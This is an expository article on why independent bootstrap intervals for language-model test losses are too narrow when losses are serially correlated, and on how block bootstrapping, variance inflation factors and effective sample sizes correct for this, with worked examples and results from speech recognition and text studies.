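# Block bootstrap confidence intervals for test losses on sequentially correlated text

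## Test losses, confidence intervals and the bootstrap

The block bootstrap estimates the margin of error of an average when the values come in a sequence and neighbouring values resemble each other. Statisticians developed it in the 1980s for time series. The same problem arises in testing language models, the neural networks that predict text piece by piece. Researchers let a model predict a text that was not in its training data, average its errors over thousands or millions of predictions, and often report a 95% confidence interval around the average. The most common ways of calculating that interval assume that the errors are independent, but in running text they usually are not, because a hard passage tends to stay hard for a while.

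### Loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The per-token loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, measured in nats. A token with probability 1 has a loss of 0, a token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, and every tenfold drop in probability adds 2.303.

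Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. The losses are 0.693, 1.386, 2.303 and 0.223, which add up to 4.605, so the mean loss is 1.151 nats. Half of the total comes from the third token, which had a probability of only 0.1. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss, here e^1.151 = 3.16. A model that spread its probability evenly over 3.16 options at every step would have the same perplexity.

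A small difference in loss, measured in nats, is about equal to the relative difference in perplexity, so 0.02 nats is about 2%. In *GatedV*, Yu and Zhou (2026) trained a language model of 26 million parameters with and without a small change to its attention layers, which mix information between tokens. Perplexity on text outside the training data was 20.233 without the change and 19.748 with it, which correspond to losses of about 3.01 and 2.98 nats. Many published improvements are of this size, so the margin of error matters.

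A mean loss also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and on the context window, the stretch of text that a model reads at once when its losses are computed. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives an example with the large version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on a set of Wikipedia articles. The perplexity is 19.44 with separate windows of 1,024 tokens and 16.44 with overlapping windows, which give the model at least 512 earlier tokens of context for almost every prediction. Changing the windows alone lowers the loss by 0.17 nats, about seven times the gap between Yu and Zhou's two models. Confidence intervals don't account for such differences, so any comparison has to use the same tokenizer and windows throughout.

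### The test text as a sample

People almost always measure a model's loss on a set of articles to learn about its loss on a larger body of text. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a question-and-answer test as random draws from an unseen "super-population", and the analyst wants the mean score over that population. For test losses, the counterpart is the mean loss over all the text that the same source could have supplied, which we call the true mean loss. The mean loss over the test text is an estimate of it, and other text from the source would have given a different estimate.

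Results on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with a validation set and a test set, give a feel for the distances involved. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares two versions of a network that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The standard version has a perplexity of 33.79 on the validation set and 35.52 on the test set, the modified version 32.72 and 34.35. So the modification gains about 0.03 nats on either set, while the step from one set to the other costs each model about 0.05. Someone who had only the standard model's validation score and the modified model's test score would rank the two the wrong way round. (Researchers tune their models on validation sets, which may account for part of the gap.)

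A 95% confidence interval expresses this kind of uncertainty as a range calculated from the sample. If one drew many samples from the same source and calculated an interval from each, 95% of the intervals should contain the true mean. The share that actually contain it is the coverage of the procedure used to calculate them. Coverage is a property of the procedure, not of a single interval, which either contains the true mean or doesn't. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, also asks that the 5% of misses split evenly, 2.5% on each side. People who report a difference nearly always report its direction too, and an interval that errs mostly on one side will mislead them about the direction.

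Actual coverage can be well below the stated 95%, and one cannot detect this from a single test set. Measuring coverage requires knowing the true mean, which in practice means using artificial data. One generates many samples, computes an interval from each, and counts how many intervals contain the true mean. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) uses this method to compare coverage with the stated confidence level for several kinds of interval. The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the mean of many independent values approximately follows a bell curve. In Miller's notation, this interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the n values divided by √n.

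The repeated samples in the definition are samples of text. Yu and Zhou kept their trained models fixed when they calculated intervals, so the intervals don't include variation from the training seed, the random number that sets a training run's initial weights and data order. They report separately that, over three seeds, the standard deviation of the perplexity was 0.068 for the baseline and 0.047 for the changed model.

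### The independent bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula with computation. Because the distribution behind a sample is unknown, Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed using the sample in its place. This means giving each of the n observed values probability 1/n and drawing new samples from the resulting distribution.

1. From the n values of the loss series (the losses of the test set in text order, one per token, context window or batch), draw n values at random with replacement. Some values will turn up several times and others not at all.
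2. Compute the mean of this resample.
3. Repeat both steps some 10,000 times and keep all the means.
4. Sort the means and take the 2.5th and the 97.5th percentile as the limits of the interval.

The result is a percentile interval. Because each draw is independent of the others, we call this procedure the independent bootstrap to distinguish it from the block bootstrap.

Take an invented loss series of twelve context windows of equal length, with these mean losses in nats:

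2.6, 2.8, 2.7, 3.1, 3.4, 3.6, 3.5, 3.2, 2.9, 2.7, 2.6, 2.9

The mean is 3.0. One resample might contain the fifth value three times, the fourth and eighth not at all, and each of the others once, giving a mean of 3.04. After 10,000 such resamples, the middle 95% of the means lie between roughly 2.8 and 3.2. Hesterberg points out that a percentile interval can be converted using any transformation that keeps the order of the values, so we can get the limits for perplexity without resampling again. Taking the exponential of each limit gives an appropriately asymmetric interval of 16.4 to 24.5 around a perplexity of 20.1.

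Taking more bootstrap resamples does not add evidence. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses 10,000 and notes that this number affects only how precisely the percentiles are computed; the sample size is still the number of test examples. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use, and more when a result is borderline. About 15,000 are needed for a 95% chance that the tail beyond a limit, nominally 2.5%, contains between 2.25% and 2.75% of the full bootstrap distribution. The reason to take so many is that two people with the same data should not reach different conclusions because their random draws differed. Resampling also does not improve the estimate, because the resampled means scatter around the observed mean rather than the true one.

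In small samples the percentile interval is too narrow, even when its other assumptions hold. Resampled means vary less than they should by a factor of √((n−1)/n), and the interval ignores error in the estimated spread. For ten values from a bell-shaped distribution, Hesterberg calculates that the interval misses the true mean 4.8% of the time on each side instead of 2.5%; for eighty values the figure is 2.8%. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) resampled the losses of 50 validation batches, and at that size the problem is already slight. Skewed data need larger samples, and per-token losses are skewed, with many values near zero and a few very large ones. For a moderately skewed population, Hesterberg estimates that an accurate textbook interval requires 5,000 values or more, and most test sets have far more tokens than that.

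For a plain mean of many independent values, the textbook and bootstrap intervals are nearly the same, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary in that case. The bootstrap is useful when the sampling scheme or the statistic is more complicated.

Both methods assume that values are independent, and running text violates this assumption. Efron's procedure is for a random sample from a single distribution, where knowing one value doesn't help in guessing the next. Hesterberg's rule of thumb is that one should normally resample in the way the original sample was drawn. Yu and Zhou come close to following this rule. Their test set has one window of 256 predicted tokens from each of 2,048 documents, which come from distinct groups of web domains, and they resampled the documents. This gave an interval from −0.0255 to −0.0232 nats around an estimated loss difference of −0.0243 between their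 two models. Many other test sets are long stretches of continuous text. Their tokens or windows weren't sampled independently at random, so a bootstrap that resamples them independently doesn't match how the data were collected. Miller likewise says that when several test questions share one passage of text, their inclusion is not independent, which violates a key assumption of both the central limit theorem and the bootstrap.

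### Serial correlation

Serial correlation measures how far the values of a series depend on their neighbours. At lag k it is the correlation between values that lie k places apart. To estimate it, write x₁ to xₙ for the series and m for its mean, and compute

r(k) = Σ (xₜ − m)(xₜ₊ₖ − m) / Σ (xₜ − m)²

where the upper sum runs over the n − k pairs at distance k and the lower one over all n values. The products in the upper sum are positive when both members of a pair lie on the same side of the mean. If most pairs do, r(k) is positive.

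The twelve losses above were arranged to show this. They start below the mean of 3.0, stay above it from the fourth window to the eighth, then fall below it again. At lag 1, the numerator is 0.96 and the denominator is 1.38, so the serial correlation is 0.70. It drops to 0.23 at lag 2 and −0.33 at lag 3. The negative value means little, because deviations from a series' own mean always add up to zero, which forces some correlations to be negative in so short a series.

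Now put the same twelve losses in another order:

3.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.5, 3.6, 2.7, 2.8, 3.1, 2.6, 2.7, 3.2, 2.9

The correlation at lag 1 is now −0.01, so a hard window is no longer a sign that the next one will be hard. The mean is still 3.0. The independent bootstrap draws single values and ignores their order, so it gives the same interval of roughly 2.8 to 3.2 for both series. But the first series amounts to one hard passage between two easier ones, and a different stretch from the same source might have contained two hard passages, or none.

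Soon after Efron's paper, statisticians addressed this difficulty by resampling runs of consecutive values instead of single ones. Bühlmann (2002), in *Bootstraps for Time Series*, traces the idea to Hall (1985), who studied patterns in space in *Resampling a coverage pattern* and warned that resampling distorts some of the interactions in the data and so introduces bias. Carlstein (1986), in *The Use of Subseries Values for Estimating the Variance*, cut a series into adjacent stretches and used the differences between them to estimate how much a statistic varies. Bühlmann credits the breakthrough to Kunsch (1989), who extended the bootstrap to stationary observations, whose statistical behaviour stays the same along the whole series. In *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*, Kunsch drew blocks at random with replacement and tested the method on sunspot numbers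 and simulated data.

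## Why independent resampling gives intervals that are too narrow

The independent bootstrap gave the same interval for both orders of the twelve losses. That interval is about right if the losses are independent, but too narrow if hard windows cluster, because the windows of a hard passage all raise the mean instead of offsetting one another. The size of the error depends on how strongly the losses are correlated and over what distance.

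### The variance of a correlated mean

Suppose that every value in the loss series has the same variance s² and that the correlation between two values depends only on their distance. Let rₖ be the true correlation at lag k, which the sample correlation r(k) estimates. The mean of two neighbouring values has variance s²(1 + r₁)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance if r₁ is 0, but doesn't reduce it if r₁ is 1, because the second value then repeats the first.

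The variance of the sum of n values is the sum of all the entries in their n × n covariance matrix, as Politis (2003) points out in *The Impact of Bootstrap Methods on Time Series Analysis*.

1. The n cells on the diagonal pair each value with itself, and each holds s².
2. At lag k there are n − k pairs. Each pair appears twice in the table, so 2(n − k) cells hold s²rₖ.
3. The mean is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the total divided by n².

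This gives

variance of the mean = (s²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) rₖ]

where the sum runs over the lags from 1 to n − 1. The weight 1 − k/n reflects the shrinking number of pairs: a series of twelve values has eleven pairs at lag 1 and a single pair at lag 11. In a long series the weights are close to 1 at all the lags that matter, and the bracket approaches 1 + 2 Σ rₖ, as *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) shows for averages over simulated chains of values.

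### What shuffling destroys

The independent bootstrap ignores order, so the values in a resample are uncorrelated at every lag. The variance of the resampled means is therefore the observed variance of single values divided by n, which estimates s²/n, the part of the formula in front of the bracket. The textbook interval uses the same estimate and is too narrow for the same reason.

Politis calls this effect "scrambling" and credits Singh (1981) with the early proof that the bootstrap then fails. Bühlmann states that for a time-series bootstrap to be valid, n times the bootstrap variance must approach the same limit as n times the true variance. Under independent resampling, the first approaches s² but the second approaches s²(1 + 2 Σ rₖ). A larger test set doesn't improve coverage, because it shrinks the interval and the actual error in the same proportion. An interval with 74% coverage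 at ten thousand tokens still has 74% at ten million.

Correlation also enlarges the bootstrap's small-sample error. When the n values are independent, the sample variance the bootstrap uses is too low by a fraction 1/n on average. Correlation multiplies this fraction by the same factor by which it multiplies the variance of the mean. If that factor is 3, the shortfall is a negligible 0.3% with 1,000 values but 25% with twelve.

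### Variance inflation factor and effective sample size

The bracket is the variance inflation factor, the true variance of the mean divided by the variance it would have if the values were independent. Survey statisticians call it the design effect, and *M-CaStLe* (2026), which looks for causes and effects in gridded climate-style data, uses both names. An interval's width depends on the standard error, so it grows with the square root of the factor. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the example of a factor of 1.5, which requires an interval about 22.5% wider.

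Dividing n by the factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent values that would estimate the mean with the same precision. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that with a factor of 20, about 20 correlated values provide as much information as one independent value.

The factor is hard to estimate. Putting the observed r(k) into the formula at every lag gives 0 for any series. This happens because the deviations from the mean add up to zero, and expanding the square of their sum shows that 1 + 2 Σ r(k) = 0. (The weights are already inside r(k), whose numerator has only n − k terms.) Politis explains that the estimates at long lags are unreliable and that one has to shrink them or leave them out.

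*Online Causal Configuration for Networked Systems via Doubly Robust Steady-State Learning* (2026) sums the estimated autocorrelations up to a chosen lag and counts negative estimates as zero. With a maximum lag of 2, the twelve losses in their original order get a factor of 1 + 2 × (0.70 + 0.23) = 2.86 and an effective sample size of 4.2. The interval would run from about 2.7 to 3.3 instead of 2.8 to 3.2. In the shuffled order, the estimates at both lags are negative, so the factor is 1 and the effective sample size is 12. The two orders now get different intervals, although twelve values are far too few for a reliable estimate.

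Negative correlations make the factor smaller than 1. If an easy piece tends to follow a hard one, their errors partly cancel, and the mean is more precise than s²/n implies. The independent bootstrap then gives an interval that is too wide. The rule above is designed to give up this gain because negative correlations estimated from short series are often just noise.

The factor depends on the sum of the correlations at all lags, so the correlation between immediate neighbours can be a poor guide to it. In a long series with a correlation of 0.5 at lag 1 and none beyond, the factor is 2. With a correlation of only 0.02 at each of the first hundred lags and none beyond, the factor is 5, though someone who checked only lag 1 would probably dismiss the correlation as negligible.

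### When correlation fades at a steady rate

The simplest model of a correlated series is the first-order autoregressive one. Each value's deviation from the true mean is f times the previous deviation plus a new, independent disturbance. After k steps, a share fᵏ of the original deviation remains, so rₖ = fᵏ. In a long series the sum over all lags is f + f² + f³ + … = f/(1 − f), and the variance inflation factor tends to

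1 + 2f/(1 − f) = (1 + f)/(1 − f)

For f = 0.5 the factor is 3, so intervals should be √3 = 1.73 times as wide as the independent bootstrap makes them. The limit is a good approximation even for fairly short series, since the exact factor with 100 values is 2.96. An interval that should extend 1.96 true standard errors to each side extends only 1.96/1.73 = 1.13, and a bell curve has about 74% of its area within that distance of the centre. A nominal 95% interval therefore misses the true mean about 26% of the time. If two models were equally good and their loss differences had this correlation, about one comparison in four would look statistically significant.

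| f | Variance inflation factor | Necessary widening | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval | Effective size of 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 92% | 818 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 85% | 538 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 1.73 | 74% | 333 |
| 0.7 | 5.67 | 2.38 | 59% | 176 |
| 0.9 | 19.0 | 4.36 | 35% | 53 |

The intervals are only slightly too narrow when correlation is weak, but the error rises steeply as correlation grows. The course notes *Accounting for Autocorrelation* recommend this formula as a convenient shortcut because it needs only the lag-1 correlation, but its accuracy depends on how well the model fits the data. For the twelve losses, with a lag-1 correlation of 0.70, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 2, half the figure from the first two lags. The model implies a correlation of 0.49 at lag 2, but the observed one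 was 0.23. The formula can also overstate the effective sample size. If correlation lingers at long lags, as in the example with a hundred small correlations, it gives a factor close to 1.

### Groups of equally correlated values

Sometimes the values fall into groups, such as the tokens of one window or the sentences of one speaker. Suppose that each group has m values, that any two values in the same group have the correlation r, and that different groups are independent. The sum of one group then has m variances of s² and m(m − 1) covariances of s²r. Compared with independent values, its variance is larger by the factor

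1 + (m − 1)r

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves the same formula for repeated answers to one question and confirms it by simulation. The effective size of a group of m values is m/(1 + (m − 1)r), which never exceeds 1/r. With r = 0.4, the limit is 2.5 independent values. A group of 5 is worth 1.9 and a group of 30 is worth 2.4, so the 25 additional values add about half an independent value.

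At the other extreme, groups of one have a factor of exactly 1. The human votes on answers to prompts in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) are close to this case because few prompts occur more than once. Allowing for correlation within prompts left the standard errors practically unchanged, with a median ratio of 1.000.

Anglin simulated texts by 2,000 people to test the effect on coverage. A classifier was right about 90% of the time, but its accuracy varied from person to person, so results for the same person had a correlation of about 0.1. With about three texts per person, ordinary bootstrap intervals covered the true value about 92% of the time. The formula gives a factor of 1.2 and a predicted coverage of 93% for this case. For 30 texts per person, it gives a factor of 3.9 and a predicted coverage of 68%.

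When groups differ in size, Anglin considers the average size a reasonable substitute for m. The average can be much too low, because large groups contribute a larger share of the pairs than of the values. The exact formula uses the size-weighted average, which is the average size of the group that a randomly chosen value belongs to. In the 946 documents studied in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the plain average is 14.8 sentences per document and the weighted average is 26.4. With r = 0.1, the factor would be 2.4 using the plain average and 3.5 using the weighted one. The same study scored the sentences with a program that finds names in text and measured how precisely a sample of about 1,000 sentences estimates the share of scores below a cutoff. Sampling whole documents instead of single sentences reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 1.6 to 3.1, depending on the cutoff.

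Resampling tokens causes the same problem in evaluations of language models. *Squeezing the Cache, Preserving the Truth* (2026) compares methods of saving memory by their per-token losses, with 64 predicted tokens in each context window. Tokens in a window share the preceding text and the author's style, so the study resamples whole windows, on the grounds that resampling single tokens would give intervals that are too narrow. One test uses eleven windows from a collection of books, so the bootstrap treats 704 tokens as eleven values. If the tokens in a window had a correlation of only 0.05, the variance of the mean loss would be 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15 times what it would be for independent tokens, and resampling tokens would make the interval about half as wide as it should be. Resampling windows accounts for correlation within them but not for any correlation between neighbouring windows.

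### Evidence from speech recognition

*Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (Liu and Peng, 2019) provides the most direct test of these formulas on a language task, speech recognition. It compares the independent bootstrap with one that resamples whole groups of utterances. Both are applied to the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

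They began with artificial data. Each test set had 3,000 utterances of 100 words. System A had a true error rate of 10.0% and system B one of 9.5%, so the true difference was −0.5 percentage points. The utterances formed groups of 5 or 30. Error counts were correlated within a group and independent between groups. For each setting, they generated 1,000 test sets, calculated both kinds of interval from 1,000 resamples each, and counted how many intervals of each kind contained −0.5.

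The table compares their results with the predictions of the equal-group formula. Widening is the width of the block interval divided by the width of the ordinary interval.

| Group size | r | Widening, formula | Widening, simulation | Ordinary coverage, formula | Ordinary coverage, simulation | Block coverage, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 93% | 92.7% | 95.2% |
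| 5 | 0.1 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 90% | 90.1% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 86% | 86.2% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.61 | 1.60 | 78% | 76.9% | 94.0% |
| 30 | 0.05 | 1.57 | 1.53 | 79% | 78.1% | 95.2% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 1.97 | 1.93 | 68% | 69.2% | 94.9% |
| 30 | 0.2 | 2.61 | 2.57 | 55% | 54.4% | 94.7% |
| 30 | 0.4 | 3.55 | 3.50 | 42% | 41.2% | 95.9% |

The simulation agrees closely with the formula throughout. With 1,000 test sets, chance alone moves the coverage figures by about a percentage point. The simulated widening is slightly below the formula's value, partly because r is the correlation between the bell-curve variables Liu and Peng used to generate the error counts, and the counts themselves are a little less correlated.

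The ordinary interval was 0.30 percentage points wide in every row, whatever the correlation. In the last row, the block interval was 1.05 points wide and extended about half a point to each side. This half-width is as large as the true difference between the systems, so with 3,000 such utterances the block interval would fail to separate them about half the time. The ordinary interval would appear to separate them on nearly every such test set. Using blocks did no harm when the utterances were independent, since both methods gave equally wide intervals, with coverage of 94.1% and 94.7%.

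These simulations favour the block bootstrap because it was given the exact group boundaries, the groups were independent, and there were at least 100 of them. Liu and Peng also prove that the block estimate of the variance converges to the true value if the number and size of the groups both keep growing and correlation between groups is absent or negligible. Real data may not meet these conditions.

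They then compared two of their own recognition systems on two sets of real recordings. The first had 13,987 utterances from 235 conversations, and each conversation was a block. The second, the AMI collection of recorded meetings, had 25,741 utterances in 135 blocks, each containing everything one speaker said in one meeting.

| | Conversations | AMI meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in word error rate (percentage points) | −1.47 | −1.80 |
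| Standard error, ordinary bootstrap | 0.074 | 0.067 |
| Standard error, block bootstrap | 0.116 | 0.153 |
| 95% interval, ordinary | −1.61 to −1.32 | −1.94 to −1.67 |
| 95% interval, block | −1.69 to −1.24 | −2.09 to −1.51 |

The block standard error was 1.57 times the ordinary one for the conversations and 2.28 times for the meetings. Squaring these ratios gives variance inflation factors of about 2.5 and 5.2, and effective sample sizes of roughly 5,700 and 4,900 utterances. By this measure, the meetings contain less information than the conversations despite having nearly twice as many utterances. Both improvements were large enough that the wider intervals still exclude zero by a wide margin, but an improvement of 0.2 points on the meetings would have looked significant only with the ordinary standard error.

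The equal-group formula also gives a rough estimate of the correlations behind these figures. Blocks averaged about 60 utterances in the conversations and 190 in the meetings, so a correlation of only about 0.02 between two utterances in the same block would produce the observed inflation in both collections. Because the meeting blocks were so large, even this small correlation was enough to more than double the standard error for the meetings.

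This study used conversations and speakers as blocks rather than stretches of running text, and it measured word errors rather than a language model's loss. Its figures therefore confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence of how large the inflation is for test losses. The real recordings also cannot show which interval has the right coverage.

The choice of blocks also affects the interval's width. Liu and Peng (2023), in *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation*, used a test set from LibriSpeech, a collection of read-aloud speech, with 2,939 utterances from 33 speakers. The ordinary 95% interval for a single system's error rate was 9.66% to 10.53%. Using speakers as blocks made it more than four times as wide, at 8.40% to 12.20%. For the difference between two systems, which share much of a speaker's difficulty, the interval's width grew only from 0.55 to 1.19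 percentage points.

They suspected that whole speakers were too coarse as blocks, so they split each speaker's utterances into smaller blocks by similarity of content. This narrowed the single-system interval to 8.79%–11.65%. The split assumes that two utterances by the same person are independent if their content differs enough. That is doubtful for speech, because a strong accent or a poor microphone affects all of a person's utterances. The interval may be narrower only because the smaller blocks leave out some of the correlation.

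## Why neighbouring pieces of text have similar losses

Losses on text from the same document can be correlated, much as a shared accent or microphone can correlate losses on recordings of the same speaker. Sentences and paragraphs add shorter patterns, and cutting the text into context windows for the test adds another. These patterns affect the precision of a mean loss in different ways.

### Topic, author and style

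A document's subject, author and style usually stay the same throughout, and all of them affect how predictable the text is. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) compared genres using OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. With the same length of context, the model had clearly higher losses on poems than on Wikipedia articles or general web pages. A run of poems in a test set would therefore raise the losses over thousands of tokens.

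Losses also vary a good deal within a genre. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) measured four models' losses on 32-token stretches at up to four places in each of 500 digitised historical books and 500 long scientific documents. The spread in loss between documents and between stretches was many times larger than the change in any one stretch's loss when the models saw more of the preceding text. This comparison doesn't separate variation between documents from variation within them, so it doesn't give the correlation between the losses on two stretches of the same document.

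Dependence in the text also differs from correlation in the losses. Scheibner and colleagues measured how much one character reveals about another. Most of this information disappears within 5 to 10 characters, but in web pages a small remainder extends over thousands. A good model uses these connections to lower its losses. If it used them perfectly, each loss would be the expected loss at that point plus a surprise, and the surprises would be uncorrelated because the expected loss already takes all the earlier text into account. The losses would still be correlated wherever the expected loss stays high or low for a while, as in a list of chemical names, which is hard to predict even for a model that recognises it as one.

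### Sentence and paragraph openings

Linguists call the per-token loss surprisal, and some measure it in bits (1 nat is 1.44 bits), so figures from different studies are not directly comparable. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2025) reports surprisal in six languages, measured with one model of about seven billion parameters for each. In the English texts, 347 Wall Street Journal articles, mean surprisal was 1.08 for the last token of a sentence, 6.05 for the first token of the next sentence, and 2.54 for tokens away from any boundary. The paper's averages over two tokens imply about 4.0 for the second token, so most of the rise above 2.54 is gone by then. At paragraph boundaries, mean surprisal rose from 1.03 to 6.34 in English and from 1.47 to 7.75 in German.

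They then tested whether surprisal rises and falls periodically by fitting sine waves scaled to the length of each sentence, paragraph or elementary discourse unit (roughly a clause). Waves scaled to elementary discourse units predicted surprisal best in every language except Spanish. In English they reduced the mean squared error from 9.91 to 9.46. With the surprisals in random order, the error was 10.80. The periodic pattern is therefore real, but together with boundaries, word length and position it accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in English surprisal.

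The same regressions suggest that the surprisals of adjacent tokens are only weakly related after allowing for boundaries, token length and position in the document. An extra unit of surprisal on one token predicted at most 0.08 units more on the next. In English and Brazilian Portuguese, the previous token's surprisal was such a weak predictor that the selection procedure didn't consistently keep it. Many small correlations can still make the variance inflation factor large, as in the earlier example with a hundred of them.

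Sentence lengths vary, so some passages have more sentence boundaries than others, and this affects their mean loss. According to the two-token averages, each English sentence boundary adds about 2.7 to the total surprisal of the four tokens around it. A passage with 20-token sentences has about 21 more boundaries per thousand tokens than one with 35-token sentences. If the pattern is the same in both, the passage with shorter sentences has a mean surprisal about 0.06 higher. Long stretches of dialogue or other short sentences may therefore have higher losses. Tsipidi, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story*, found that a token's place in larger structures also helps predict its surprisal, again using the losses of single models.

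The size of the rise depends on how much earlier text the model has as context. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) measured surprisal per word in illustrated stories in 13 languages with Google's Gemma 3 4B. Surprisal rose by 12.4 from the last word of one English paragraph to the first word of the next when the model processed each paragraph on its own, but by only 3.9 when its context included the preceding paragraphs. The corresponding rises for German sentences were 18.4 and 4.4. (The tables print these rises with a minus sign.)

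### The start of a context window

At the start of a context window, a model has no earlier text to use, just as when it sees a paragraph on its own. Its losses are high at first and fall as the context grows. Lufkin and colleagues found no length at which the fall stopped. Their estimates imply that each doubling of the context lowers the loss by roughly 77% to 83% as much as the previous doubling did. If a test cuts the text into separate windows of 1,024 tokens, this decline starts again in each window.

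A repeating pattern affects the mean differently from a hard passage. Suppose each window has four tokens, with expected losses of 4, 3, 3 and 2 nats. The deviations from the mean of 3 are 1, 0, 0 and −1. In a long series containing only this pattern, the serial correlation is −0.5 at lag 1, 0 at lag 2, −0.5 at lag 3 and 1 at lag 4. These four values repeat indefinitely at longer lags, but the correlations at any four consecutive lags add up to 0, and the mean of any number of whole windows is exactly 3.

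Another test text of the same length would have the same number of window starts, but it might have more or fewer hard passages. The window pattern therefore adds no uncertainty to the mean. But the independent bootstrap, if it draws single tokens, can draw too many or too few from the starts of windows, which makes its interval wider than necessary. Correlation that fades with distance usually makes the interval too narrow. Someone estimating the variance inflation factor from data can also confuse the two patterns. For example, counting negative correlations as zero would keep the 1 at every fourth lag and discard the −0.5s that offset it.

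Overlapping windows shrink the pattern. In Hugging Face's example, each window of 1,024 tokens begins 512 tokens after the previous one, and after the first window only the second half of each counts towards the loss. These tokens have between 512 and 1,023 tokens of context, so the pattern repeats every 512 tokens and the context only doubles within each repeat. If the window moves by one token at a time, every prediction after the first window has the full context and the pattern disappears, but the model has to process a whole window for each token. Overlap doesn't remove correlation that comes from the text itself, since a document that is hard to predict is still hard to predict with more context.

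The window pattern may differ between models. Scheibner and colleagues compared the mean losses of four models on 30,000 web texts. The models disagreed most with fewer than 100 characters of context (about 20 to 25 tokens), while three of them agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. The paired loss difference between two such models could therefore be concentrated at the beginning of each window. This is the section's only evidence on differences between models, and it concerns average losses at each context length. None of the studies calculated the serial correlation of paired loss differences.

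### Documents joined into one stream

Test documents rarely fill a whole number of windows. Hugging Face's code joins the test text into one stream, with blank lines in between, and cuts it into windows of fixed length. An article of 3,500 tokens touches four or five windows of 1,024 tokens, and the first and last usually also contain part of another article. Neighbouring windows therefore often share an article, which correlates their losses even if the articles are independent.

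Joining also means that most articles begin partway through a window. The model then has plenty of context, but it comes from an unrelated article. Losses are likely to rise at the start of each article, as they do at the start of a window, but at irregular intervals because articles differ in length. Tsipidi and colleagues' baseline regressions are consistent with this, since surprisal fell from the beginning of a document to its end in five of the six languages, by about 0.4 in English.

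How far the correlation reaches depends on the collection. The Wall Street Journal articles average 721 tokens, so a window of 1,024 would typically contain parts of two or three articles, and two windows a short distance apart would share none. The documents that Lufkin and colleagues used run to about 131,000 tokens, or 128 windows.

### Long-range dependence and the Hurst parameter

Under long-range dependence, correlation declines so slowly that its sum over all lags has no finite limit, whereas the sum is finite in the first-order autoregressive model. The Hurst parameter H measures this dependence. Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani (2024), in *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction*, estimated H for text as follows.

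1. For each of the first n losses, take its deviation from the mean of the losses so far, and keep a running total of these deviations.
2. Subtract the lowest point of the running total from the highest. Long runs above or below the mean make this range large.
3. Divide the range by the standard deviation of the n losses.
4. Repeat this for increasing n and find the power nᴴ that fits the results best.

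H is 0.5 for a series of independent values and close to 1 for a strongly persistent one. The series here were the per-token losses of PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, on the first 2,000 or so tokens of documents with more than 4,000. The documents came from the validation set of the Pile, a mixed collection of text and code. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues scaled the losses to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, apparently for each document separately, which removes differences in average loss between documents. Their overall estimate of H was 0.70 ± 0.09. Across twelve models, median estimates ranged from 0.64 to 0.69 and tended to be higher for larger models.

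In theory, if H is above 0.5, the variance inflation factor grows in proportion to n to the power 2H − 1, where n is the length of the text. With H = 0.7, ten times as much text would multiply the factor by 2.5, and halving the standard error would take about ten times as much text rather than four times as much. Block bootstrap intervals would then also be too narrow.

The same study gives a reason for doubt. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured the Joseph exponent, J, which describes how fast the spread of summed losses grows with the number of tokens in the sum. J is directly relevant to the standard error of a mean. It is 0.5 for independent values and would equal H if the theoretical relation above held.

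| Type of text | H | J |
|---|---|---|
| Program code (GitHub) | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Scientific papers (ArXiv) | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Web pages (OpenWebText) | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Court opinions | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Medical papers (PubMed) | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The overall J was 0.49 ± 0.08, so within about 2,000 tokens the spread of the sums grew no faster than it would for independent values. The variance inflation factor may still be above 1, but these figures give no sign that it keeps growing with length. They don't rule out growth either, because subtracting each document's own mean lowers J somewhat at long distances. The mathematics exercises have a strikingly low J, probably because each document strings together unrelated questions of similar form. A repeating sequence of easy and hard tokens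 largely cancels out in a sum, as the window pattern does.

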